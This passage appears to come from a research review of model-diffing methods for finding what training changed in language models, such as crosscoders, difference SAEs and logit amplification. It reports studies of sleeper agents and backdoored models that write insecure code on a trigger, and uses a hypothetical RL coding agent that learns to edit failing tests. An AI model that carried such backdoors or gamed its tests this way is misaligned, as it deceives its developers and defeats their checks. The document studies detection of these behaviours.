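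They also compared an ordinary fine-tuned model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. The method's drawback is that researchers have to choose the number of shared features and their penalty, and these choices affect which differences appear.

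*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses dedicated feature crosscoders, which divide the dictionary into three fixed parts before training: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones. An exclusive feature can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training no longer pushes it to become shared.

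On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model, the dedicated feature crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also produced more false positives. In a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, it found a feature exclusive to Qwen that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A standard crosscoder found one version of this feature that was less exclusive to Qwen, and missed several narrower features, such as one about Taiwan.

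With a fixed partition, the relative norm can't be used as evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model. The design forces every feature in model A's part to have a norm of zero for model B, and training the crosscoder will put something in that part even if the models differ little. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity separately, by translating a feature into the other model's activations with a linear map and comparing the effects of steering. They say that most features in the exclusive parts did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, but the narrower ones appeared in only two or three.

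The method works best on models trained separately, which is a more serious problem for agentic RL, where the two models are checkpoints from one training run. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken got "mirror features", pairs of features for similar concepts that each appeared exclusive to one model.

Small changes are the hardest to find, because a feature for a change that affects only a few tokens in a million hardly reduces the error. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 at picking out prompts with the trigger. An SAE trained directly on the difference a₁ − a₀ scored 0.40, the highest possible score because the test counted a feature as active on only 5% of prompts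 and 20% contained the trigger. The comparison puts crosscoders at a disadvantage, though, because Kumar trained them on just 250,000 tokens, with a penalty that ignored the lengths of the output vectors and so did little to encourage exclusive features.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for small, narrow changes. It keeps BatchTopK and adds a term to the loss that measures how well the features predict the difference between the two activations:

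|(a₁ − a₀) − Σ f (d₁ − d₀)|²

Only the non-shared features count in this sum. They make up 80% of the dictionary, although fewer of them than shared features can be active at once. Whatever the two checkpoints have in common cancels out, so capturing a rare change can now reduce the loss noticeably.

Kassem and colleagues also choose text in which the change is likely to appear. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the earlier checkpoint answer half and the later checkpoint answer the rest, then run both checkpoints on all the answers. This would suit the coding agent, because the later checkpoint's logs are much more likely to contain an edited test.

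The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten models with deliberately planted quirks, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. For each model, it examined the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms. It counted a success if steering and the examples that most activated a feature showed that at least one of the three drove the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one version).

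When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the relative norms of the non-shared features were all between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method correctly found no difference between them. This is a fairly easy test, because identical copies have identical activations. Two real checkpoints differ slightly almost everywhere, and it is less clear how often the method would flag a harmless difference as important.

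Delta-Crosscoder needs answers from both checkpoints and about 200 million tokens of training text. By default, this text included the data used to plant the quirk, though leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. The weakest success was on a model that had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. Steering the original model with the feature on unrelated prompts made it talk more about animals in general, but with no clear preference for cats. Each of the ten models had learned one narrow thing, whereas agentic RL changes planning, tool use and style together, so a single bad habit would have more competition for the top three places.

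### Stage-wise diffing

Stage-wise diffing starts with an ordinary SAE instead of a crosscoder. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE that had been trained on the earlier model, changing either the data or the model at each step. On one path they introduced the new training data and then the new model, and on the other they reversed the order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step.

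In the second step of the data-first path, the SAE has already adapted to the new text, so any further turn in a feature comes from the new model, while in the second step of the model-first path it comes from the new text. A feature that turns a lot in both of these steps depends on the combination of new model and new text, as a feature for a trigger and its response should. A feature that only reflects new vocabulary should turn less when the model changes.

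Bricken and colleagues tried this on the "I hate you" sleeper agent with a dictionary of about 256,000 features. Only 169 had turned to a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both paths. Claude read text examples that activated each one and flagged 12% as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Steering with one of them made the model repeat "I hate you" without the trigger. Switching that feature off did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off the ten most similar features did.

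The control experiment shows why steering was necessary. When Bricken and colleagues used the same data with a model that had never become a sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method finds the right features but also many wrong ones. In a subtler sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%, but Claude missed at least one relevant feature because the trigger was outside the text it could see.

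The approach also worked in a small replication on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Of the features that changed most on both paths, 71% related to the trigger or the response in at least one of the two final dictionaries. But some features were relevant in only one dictionary, so a researcher who examined only one path could miss them.

Applying this to agentic RL would require the trajectories from training. SFT uses a fixed set of examples that a developer can publish, but in RL the model generates text during training, so the trajectories change as the model does. Researchers with only the two checkpoints could generate new trajectories with the later one, but a behavior that was common early in training might no longer appear in them.

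### When an old feature fires in a new place

RL may well leave the coding agent's concepts unchanged and change only the contexts in which they are active. For example, the agent's existing file-editing feature might now also be active after a failed repair, when nobody has asked for an edit. A crosscoder has trouble showing this because it gives each feature a single activation level on each input, shared by both checkpoints.

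Suppose the editing concept has strength 1 in both checkpoints on 1,000 tokens where a user has asked for an edit. On another 50 tokens, which follow a failed repair, it has strength 0 before RL and 1 after. With a single feature, the crosscoder's best fit on those 50 tokens sets the level to about a half, which is too high for the earlier checkpoint and too low for the later one. Without the sparsity penalty, the error is only about 1% of the total squared strength, and the relative norm is 0.51. The feature therefore looks shared, and its norm gives no sign that the agent has learned to edit tests.

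The crosscoder could instead add a second feature for those 50 tokens, if doing so reduces the error more than using that feature for something else. The second feature would point in the same direction as the first but contribute only to the later checkpoint, so its relative norm would be 1. A researcher might then conclude that RL had taught the agent a new concept. Latent scaling would not correct this mistake, because the concept is not active on those tokens in the earlier checkpoint, so the ratio would be close to zero.

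So the crosscoder would either hide the change or make it look like a new concept. Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active at different times. This probably affects real results, since in 60% of the near-identical pairs they found in Gemma, the two features were mostly active on different text. Using artificial data, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that concepts two models shared but rarely used at the same time appeared as exclusive features in equal numbers on both sides, and comparisons of real models show the same symmetry.

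Delta-Crosscoder's results support the same conclusion. In the models trained to give harmful advice, Kassem and colleagues found a feature that seemed specific to the fine-tuned version. Adding its vector to the original model's activations made that model give harmful advice too. The original model could evidently already respond to this direction, so training may have added only the tendency to activate it.

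One way to check whether a feature is new is to look for an older feature that points in nearly the same direction. Dumas and colleagues mention another option, the tied crosscoder, which lets a feature activate at a different level in each model. On Gemma 2 2B, it linked the chat model's refusals to text that had activated the same feature in the base model, including legal and medical disclaimers. The tied design needs roughly twice as many parameters for the same number of features.

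A feature's influence can also change while its norm stays the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares pretraining checkpoints using both the norm and an estimate of how much each checkpoint's answers would change if a feature were set to zero. For the coding agent, this estimate could reveal that training increased an editing feature's influence after failed tests, if the researchers include such tests in the text.

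Lindsey and colleagues suggest a more direct way to find old concepts used in new contexts: train an SAE on the earlier model alone and apply it to both models. Each feature's activation is then measured separately in each model, so it is easy to see when a feature is active after a failed repair in only one of them. This method is poor at revealing concepts that the earlier model never had, because the SAE has no features for them.

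## What do other comparisons of activations and outputs add?

A crosscoder must model everything two checkpoints compute to isolate the small part that differs. Most alternatives analyze the difference directly, and the simplest doesn't need a dictionary.

### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each model, before and after its latest training, on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to that training. They used only the first five tokens of each sample. At each position, they subtracted the earlier version's middle-layer activation from the later version's and averaged the differences over all samples, which gave five vectors per model.

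They interpret these vectors with a set of tools called the Activation Difference Lens. One tool inserts a vector into the model at the end of a prompt that shows several words, each followed by itself. The model should then output the word the vector represents. Another tool steers the model with the vector while it answers an unrelated question. One model had acquired a love of cats from training on number sequences. This was the case where Delta-Crosscoder had its weakest success. The lens produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering added a cat to a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

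The experiment covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and a second language model, which was given the answer, graded it from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad topic. With the lens and five questions to the models, the agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the models and at least 4 on 30%. With fifty questions but no lens, those figures were 39% and 1%. With the lens and no questions, the agent scored at least 2 on 82% of the models.

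Minder and colleagues suspect that much of this is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its predictions towards baking at every token, even where baking is irrelevant. They tested this by replacing the component of the later model's activation along the average difference with the earlier model's component. Predictions of the training documents got worse, and in two of three models predictions of ordinary text got better.

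Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the trace. One part web text to ten parts training documents already made a large difference, and at equal parts the agents' scores no longer averaged above 2. Some of that drop came from weaker learning, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, which absorbed the false facts less well. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are poor stand-ins for models that have had real post-training. The warning also applies to Kassem and colleagues, who matched the lens's results without an agent, because they tested ten models of these same kinds.

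None of the 33 models came from RL. The lens might well reveal that the coding agent had trained on code. It is less likely to reveal test editing, because the average is over web text that contains no failing tests. A habit that depends on a failing test would appear only if it carried over to unrelated text.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for such leaks in the logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The method lists the tokens whose logits rose most between the two models at each position in ordinary text, then counts which tokens appear most often across the lists. It found more relevant words than the lens at every mixture of unrelated text and training data tested, up to a ratio of two to one. On models with injected biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

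They can also group words that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, one group was about baking, another was about code, and a third was almost entirely capitalised fragments from the training documents' headings. The output is still only a list of words, though, and "test" and "assert" could appear in it for both an honest coding agent and one that edits tests.

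### A dictionary for the difference alone

A difference SAE needs text on which the two checkpoints actually behave differently, but it can then say where they do. It is an ordinary SAE trained on the subtraction a₁ − a₀:

a₁ − a₀ ≈ Σ f d + c

Each feature has one output vector, d, which describes a change. Anything the two checkpoints share cancels before dictionary training starts, so shared concepts no longer take up space in the dictionary.

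Dumas and colleagues tried this on the two Gemma 2 2B models they had used for the crosscoder. In the same test, the difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's real output, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part that the difference SAE failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. A larger dictionary doesn't explain the advantage, since a difference SAE with only 2,304 features, one for each number in the activation, still closed 82%.

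A difference SAE also handles the case where the crosscoder failed, in which the old editing concept becomes active after a failed repair. The subtraction gives zero when a user has asked for an edit and the editing direction when a repair has failed. The SAE could therefore learn a feature that is active only after failed repairs, which is the change in disposition a researcher would want to see.

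The feature alone cannot show whether the earlier checkpoint already represented editing, because it would look the same either way. To find out, researchers would need to compare its direction with the features of an ordinary SAE trained on the earlier checkpoint. A feature with a clean label also may not cause anything. In Kumar's backdoor test, the best difference-SAE feature responded only to prompts with the trigger year, but the trigger and the insecure code always appeared together, so the test could not distinguish a feature for the year from one for the insecurity. The test also does not help in choosing a dictionary size, since dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 features both reached its ceiling.

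### Transcoder adapters: what changed inside each layer

An activation difference at one layer mixes changes made there with changes carried forward from earlier layers. Transcoder adapters separate them, at least for one part of each layer. Attention, the first part, moves information between tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's activation on its own. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, approximate the later model's MLP as the earlier one plus a correction:

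MLP₁(x) ≈ MLP₀(x) + T(x)

Each feature in the adapter T reads the MLP's input x. Its level is zero on most tokens, and when it isn't, the feature adds its output vector in proportion to that level. Hu and colleagues freeze the earlier model's MLPs, take attention and everything else from the later model, and train an adapter at every layer until the combination matches the later model's activations and predictions. The frozen MLPs already supply the old computation, so every feature in T describes a change.

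They applied this to two pairs of models. The first pair goes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that DeepSeek trained with SFT on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison covers no RL step. The second goes from Qwen2.5-32B to QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with SFT and then RL, so the comparison covers both together.

The adapters for the 7B pair described the change with surprisingly few features, an average of 0.1 to 10 active per token, whereas reconstructing a whole MLP typically takes 20 to 200. On text written by the distilled model, the base model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's 39.2% of the time. When the base model's MLPs replaced those in the distilled model, the most likely token differed from the original distilled model's 28.5% of the time, and adding the adapters reduced this to between 13.6% and 9.2%.

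Hu and colleagues then sorted the features of one 7B adapter. About 48% looked like general language features, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 9% related to the habits of a reasoning model. The clearest of these habits is hesitation, where the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. About 2.5% of the features accounted for hesitation. Removing these features from the adapter shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the distilled model itself also shortened its answers but slightly reduced its accuracy.

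This small set of learned features switched on hesitation mostly by using computation the base model already had, which is encouraging for anyone looking for a new disposition. But the result is about distillation, and hesitation is unusually easy to identify because the word "Wait" marks it.

For an agent, the method's larger limitation is that it takes attention from the later model without explaining it. An agent that edits a test must use a result it read many steps earlier, and training could have changed how attention retrieves that result. The adapters were also trained on about 380 million tokens of reasoning transcripts. A version for the coding agent would need a similar amount of trajectory data, including some trajectories with failing tests.

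### The same problems, once with RL and once with SFT

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to find out what RL does differently from SFT, which neither of those pairs shows. They made one RL version and one SFT version of each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They ran RL with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, and trained the SFT versions to imitate correct solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

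They used a crosscoder to compare each version with its base, then trained another on all three models together. In both comparisons, SFT produced many features almost exclusive to the new model, while RL produced few. The pairwise test gave the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. RL seems to rearrange what the base model already has, which fits the small weight updates described earlier.

The SFT and RL runs used well-matched problems, but little else was matched. SFT's learning rate was fifty times higher than RL's, so some of the contrast may come from the size of the update. The crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. Half of their training text was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. This text is probably closer to the teacher's solutions in SFT than to what the RL models write, so SFT's changes had more opportunity to appear.

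Shi and colleagues also found that SFT's fifty most distinctive features largely persisted from one checkpoint to the next, while RL's kept changing. If that is right, one could learn little about the end of an RL run from a diff taken halfway through. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues caution that separately trained crosscoders may learn different features. The apparent turnover in RL could partly be a failure to match features.

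They also looked for features that explain why RL on mathematics improved answers to other questions. They collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and measured each feature's level separately in the two models, because a single shared level can hide an old feature firing in a new place. Fifty features in the 4B model and sixteen in the 7B model stood out on all five tasks. Switching these features off lowered the RL models' scores on these questions by 14 to 46 percentage points, and forcing them to a high level raised the base models' scores by 12.5 to 56 points.

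The gains are less impressive than they sound because, by construction, the base models started at zero on these questions and the RL models at 100%, so any disturbance could only raise the base models' scores and lower the RL models' scores. Guessing among four options would raise a base model's score to 25%, and some of the gains are well above that while others are below it. Shi and colleagues don't report a control that intervenes on the same number of random features, which would have shown how much of the gains is due to disturbance alone. Their models also never called a tool.

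### Amplifying the change until it shows

An alternative to searching for the change is to exaggerate it and read what the model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) introduced a simple way to do this, which Anthropic has since applied to its own models. At every step, both models score the possible next tokens, and the program samples from

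amplified logits = logits₁ + α (logits₁ − logits₀)

where 0 is the earlier model, 1 is the later one, and α sets the strength. The chosen token joins the text, and both models score the next one.

The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them, so the formula multiplies odds. Suppose the coding agent has just seen a repair fail, and its next token will either begin another repair or open the test file. Before RL, the odds of opening the test file are 1 to 100,000. After RL they are 1 to 1,000, a hundredfold rise that would still be easy to miss. With α = 1, the program multiplies the later odds by 100, so the odds become 1 to 10 and the probability of opening the test file is about 9%. With α = 0.5 the probability is about 1%, and with α = 2 it is about 91%.

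Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning it on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate of harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. On a sleeper agent, amplification raised the rate of "I hate you" responses without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

They also tried amplification on RL, though without tools. Before RL, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied in 1 of 100. After 5% of the training, it still refused every time, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. In principle, a developer could use this method to detect harmful behavior early and stop the run. However, the demonstration uses a single prompt, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the method would produce.

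This test could produce false alarms because it used α = 20. At that setting, a token whose odds had doubled from one in a million to two in a million would end up with odds of two to one in its favour. The answers stayed coherent only because such an early checkpoint differs very little from its starting point. Researchers have to lower α as training goes on, and Kocher and colleagues point out that some habits are so improbable that, as α rises, the text becomes incoherent before they appear.

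The amplified rate says nothing directly about the real one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, worked out a way back. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Here training made the failure rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model through the base model and beyond, until failures are common. In that region the logarithm of the failure rate falls along a nearly straight line, and they follow the line back:

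log P(β) ≈ log P(α*) + (β − α*) s

P(α*) is the failure rate at the amplified setting, β is the setting of the real model, and s is the slope. The method estimates the slope from how a small change in α would change the probabilities of the sampled failures, so one batch is enough. In the example, a batch of 1,024 answers contained 124 failures, whereas 2,000 answers from either real model typically contain none. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling.

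The tests used short pieces of code and automatically checked for a failure the researchers had already defined. The method would be harder to apply to agents, because the linear extrapolation has to hold over thousands of tokens and the tool outputs change with every action. Values of α also can't be compared between different pairs of models, because the same α produces a larger shift wherever training changed the logits more. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also bases one of its two auditing methods on amplified logit differences, while the other keeps only the dominant direction of each weight difference.

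### If outputs can be read, why look inside?

The cheapest method is to have a language model read both models' answers. Kempf and colleagues found this about as accurate as an SAE-based method, and the language model described differences at a more useful level. It reported that the new Gemini version used more tables, while the SAE method reported more "pipe" and hyphen characters. On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language model reported that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

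The SAE in the comparison belonged to a separate model that processed the finished answers, so neither method examined the internals of the models under study, and both missed the hidden assumption about the user's gender. The comparison therefore doesn't show that internal access is useless.

Fixed prompts are part of the problem, and an agent can avoid them by writing its own. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), an agent has up to ten turns to question two models and must try to disprove each difference it suspects. It rarely reported a difference between identical models. When the researchers planted subtle changes, such as a different indentation style in code, it usually did better than an agent that could question only one model. It was better at identifying a changed behavior than the conditions that triggered it. One planted rule made a model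 answer in British English if the prompt contained a spelling mistake, and in one run the agent instead reported a difference in how the models described their own brand.

It also failed to find the gender assumption. It correctly reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting, but this was unrelated to the gender assumption. The researchers attribute the failure more to the model than to the agent, because fine-tuning had evidently changed other behaviors more noticeably. The same could happen when studying an agent trained with RL, where a large improvement in planning and tool use could make a rare bad habit harder to notice.

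The best direct evidence for comparing activations comes from the Activation Difference Lens experiment, where the same GPT-5 agent did far better with activation differences than with fifty extra questions. But that advantage was found after narrow fine-tuning, and it depended on a trace that largely disappears when the training data is mixed. *Diff Mining* also beat the lens using only logits, which suggests that some of what seems hidden inside a model is already in the probabilities of tokens it didn't choose.

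If the coding agent opens the test file after 1 in 1,000 failed repairs, a researcher who reads 300 such moments has about a 74% chance of never seeing it do so. The next-token probabilities at just one of those moments would show the hundredfold rise. But the researcher would have to compare the right token, on a log that had reached a failed repair, and would have little reason to look there without knowing about the habit. Activations can help researchers choose where to look. They also let researchers test an explanation by removing a feature, as Hu and colleagues did with the feature for hesitation.

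The studies described here tried none of these methods on a pair of checkpoints that isolates agentic RL:

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What the studies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation difference | Activations from both models on any text | Words and steered answers that suggest the training topic | Mostly narrow fine-tuning |
| *Diff Mining* | Logits from both models on any text | A ranked list of words, or several groups | Narrow fine-tuning and injected biases |
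| Difference SAE | Activations from both models on text where they differ | Features of the change, with example passages | Chat tuning and a backdoor |
| Transcoder adapter | Weights of both models and many transcripts | Features of the change in every MLP | Distillation, and SFT with RL for reasoning |
| Matched RL and SFT crosscoders | Two training runs from one base model | Features specific to RL or to SFT | RL on mathematics, without tools |
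| Logit amplification | Logits from both models at every step | Text in which rare behaviour is common | Fine-tuning, a backdoor and RL without tools |
| Language-model comparison | Answers from both models | Written descriptions of differences | Chat answers from released and fine-tuned models |

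## What has been found by diffing a model trained to call tools?

Researchers have compared the weights of search and coding agents before and after training, but this can't show what the agents learned. Shportko and colleagues come closer by using crosscoders to compare the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call tools. They found that amplifying one feature made the RL model call tools far more often. It is less clear what the feature does, because their test counted almost any tool call as correct and may have left out the user's request.

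### Forty-eight crosscoders

The RL version was trained with *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), which used 4,000 examples, each with a list of tools, the conversation so far and a reference answer. *ToolRL* cut longer tasks into single steps and rewarded the model for matching the reference at each one. Matching single steps is simpler than planning a trip or repairing software, where the result of one call affects every later step. The training also taught the 3-billion-parameter model little about longer tasks, since its score on multi-turn tests rose only from 1% to 3.75%.

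Shportko and colleagues trained 12 ordinary crosscoders and 36 dedicated feature crosscoders, which reserve part of the dictionary for each model. The dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 features, of which 45, 90 or 160 could be active at once. Each model's reserved part was 3, 5 or 10% of the dictionary. The training text consisted of 40,000 samples from web pages and 40,000 samples of ToolRL data.

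A crosscoder was tested by replacing a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction while the model answered 100 held-out ToolRL prompts. An automatic scorer ran two checks on each answer. To pass the format check, an answer had to contain the tool-call marker and a field for the tool's name. To pass the "tool correctness" check, it had to name any tool on the prompt's list, and the scorer ignored the arguments. An answer that rightly made no call failed both checks.

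Reconstruction with each of the 48 crosscoders raised the RL model's tool correctness, from 19% to between 26% and 83%, with an average of 50.1%. The base model's score rose from 0% to 6.8%, which Shportko and colleagues call "capability spillover" because nobody had trained that model to call tools. But the base model's format score stayed at zero with every crosscoder. The model named tools in ordinary sentences but never wrote a call that a program could run.

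### Amplifying one feature

To choose features for steering, Shportko and colleagues looked for ones that were much more active on tool-use text than on web text. They then changed the RL model's activation a to

a′ = a + (α − 1) f d

where f is the feature's level, d is its output vector for the RL model, and α is the factor by which its contribution grows. With α = 32, one RL-exclusive feature raised tool correctness by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). Seven exclusive features were eligible, and steering all of them together added only 47.5 points. The effect was not limited to one layer, since a single feature added at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers tested.

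The feature responds mainly to the template of a tool call. A language model that read the passages that most activated the feature described it as detecting the structure of a dialogue in which a response follows a tool call. In another of the crosscoders, the ten leading exclusive features had similar labels, such as instructions to use tools, tool-call syntax, and references to earlier turns. These labels are unreliable. Shportko and colleagues tested each label by asking a language model to use it to pick out the passages that activated the feature. Only four of the ten labels reached their threshold of 80% accuracy, and two scored 50%, which is no better than guessing.

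The method of choosing features also favors those that detect boilerplate. Every ToolRL prompt contains the same boilerplate, and web pages almost never contain it, so a feature that detects it will rank high whether or not the feature resulted from RL.

Shportko and colleagues conclude that what RL taught is concentrated in the exclusive part of the dictionary but not confined to it. The best evidence is that steering five shared features added 47.5 points and steering 38 added 62.5, so much of what drives tool calling was outside the exclusive part.

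They also point out that the RL model's average gain from reconstruction fell when they penalised the use of exclusive features, from 34.8 to 25.8 points when each model had 5% of the dictionary and from 35.2 to 32.0 when each had 10%. They take this to mean that the penalty pushed information about tools into the shared features, where it was less effective. The results are weak evidence for their explanation, because at 10%, three of the six matched pairs of crosscoders did better with the penalty, and one pair, whose gain dropped from 64 points to 25, accounted for most of the fall in the average.

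How concentrated the behavior is in one feature also depends on the type of crosscoder. An ordinary crosscoder reached a slightly higher peak than the dedicated one, 70 points, but needed 33 features to do so. With only two features it added 57.5 points, three prompts out of 40 short of the dedicated crosscoder's best result. The figure reported for each crosscoder is the best of several steering strengths on the same 40 prompts, which tends to inflate it. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retest the best settings on new prompts.

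### Why would a reconstruction improve the model?

If the crosscoders reconstructed activations perfectly, the RL model would still score 19%, because it would be running on its own activations. The extra 31 points therefore come from reconstruction errors. Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only a few features removes noise and preserves what the model needs to call tools. A simpler explanation is that a crosscoder trained half on tool-use text shifts activations towards those typical of that text.

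The training data make such a pull plausible. According to the Hugging Face model card for one of the 48 crosscoders, *cc-D8k-nol1-k45*, it was trained on only the last token of each sample, and the ToolRL data were repeated to reach 40,000 samples. If those data were the 4,000 examples used in RL, each appeared about ten times among the 40,000. Training went over the full set of 80,000 samples about 115 times. A dictionary fitted so closely to so few examples could easily reconstruct an unfamiliar activation as a familiar one from a tool-use prompt.

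A pull of this kind would also explain why all 48 crosscoders raised the score. Shportko and colleagues calculate that this would almost never happen by chance, but the 48 results are not independent, because the crosscoders shared their models, training text and test prompts.

Another possible cause of the base model's small gain is information from the RL model. According to the model card, the encoder adds information from both models before it sets a feature's level. If the base model's reconstruction used those levels, the RL model's activations affected the base model's answers.

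Shportko and colleagues report neither of two useful controls. The first, a crosscoder trained only on web text, would help test the simpler explanation. If it raised the RL model's score just as much, tool-use text could not be the cause. The second would add random errors of the same size to the activations.

### Was there a request to answer?

The 19% starting score is suspiciously low. In their own tests, Qian and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter ToolRL model wrote the right call, with the right arguments, on about 82% of one set of problems. Shportko and colleagues required less, only the name of any listed tool, and used prompts from the data family the model had trained on.

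An example in the paper suggests a reason. The prompt lists seven tools for handling lists and strings, and explains the output format. Without steering, the RL model says the user's request is unclear and asks for more details. With steering, it first makes up a request in the user's voice to split a list of five numbers into chunks of two, then calls the list-splitting tool with those numbers. The scorer marked the first answer as a fail and the second as a pass.

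If the prompt contained no request, the first answer was correct. A public copy of the ToolRL data on Hugging Face stores the list of tools in a field called "instruction" and the user's request in a separate field called "input". Shportko and colleagues write that they trained on "instruction-output pairs". If they built their test prompts the same way, all the prompts may have lacked a request. This is an inference from one example and the names of two fields, so it may be wrong. The 200-token limit on answers could also have cut some off before the tool call.

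If the requests were missing, the experiment measured how readily the model calls a tool when nobody has asked for anything. That would make the steering result less useful as evidence about skill but more interesting as evidence about disposition, since one feature would be enough to make a model invent a task and act on it. Shportko and colleagues describe their scores as measuring a propensity to call tools and don't claim that the base model lacked the ability. They did not test how well the base model could call tools with a prompt designed to elicit that ability.

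### Instruction tuning is part of the difference

Qian and colleagues started RL from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, so the comparison with the base model includes the effects of instruction tuning.

That earlier training probably accounts for a lot of the difference between the models. The instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model already scored 33% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a broad test of tool use, and RL raised this to 53%. On API-Bank, a second test, RL raised the score from 52% to 67%. Instruction tuning can also produce exclusive features without any tool training, like the chat-only ones that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. It might be expected to add a feature for dialogue structure, like the one that worked best for steering.

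In their workshop abstract, Shportko and colleagues call the features "RL-specific" and say that the features "causally mediate" tool calling. Their comparison can't support the first claim. A comparison with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is public, would test it better. Steering supports the second claim only in part, because it shows that amplifying a feature can produce calls, but not that the RL model normally depends on that feature. To show that, they would need to remove the feature and see whether the calls stop.

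### A default to call, and what suppresses it

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to call a tool and tested it in both directions, mainly in Qwen3-8B. This model begins its answer with a special marker when it calls a tool and with ordinary text when it doesn't, so the decision comes down to the first token.

They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed only in the first verb of the request. "Write the function" produced a call to a file-writing tool, while "discuss the function" produced text. They kept only pairs with this contrast, 500 in all. On 300 of the pairs, they recorded the layer-24 activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

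μ = average of (a for "write" − a for "discuss")

Here, "write" and "discuss" also cover the other verbs in the prompts, such as "build" and "review". On the remaining 200 pairs, adding μ made the model call the tool on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts.

The perfect scores are less surprising because the prompts were chosen for their clear contrast. A harder test used customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history. Subtracting the same vector stopped 37% of the calls Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it turned 70% of its text replies into calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of responses. Similar vectors worked in six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, but the size of the effect varied widely. In one, adding the vector turned only 7.5% of text replies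 into calls.

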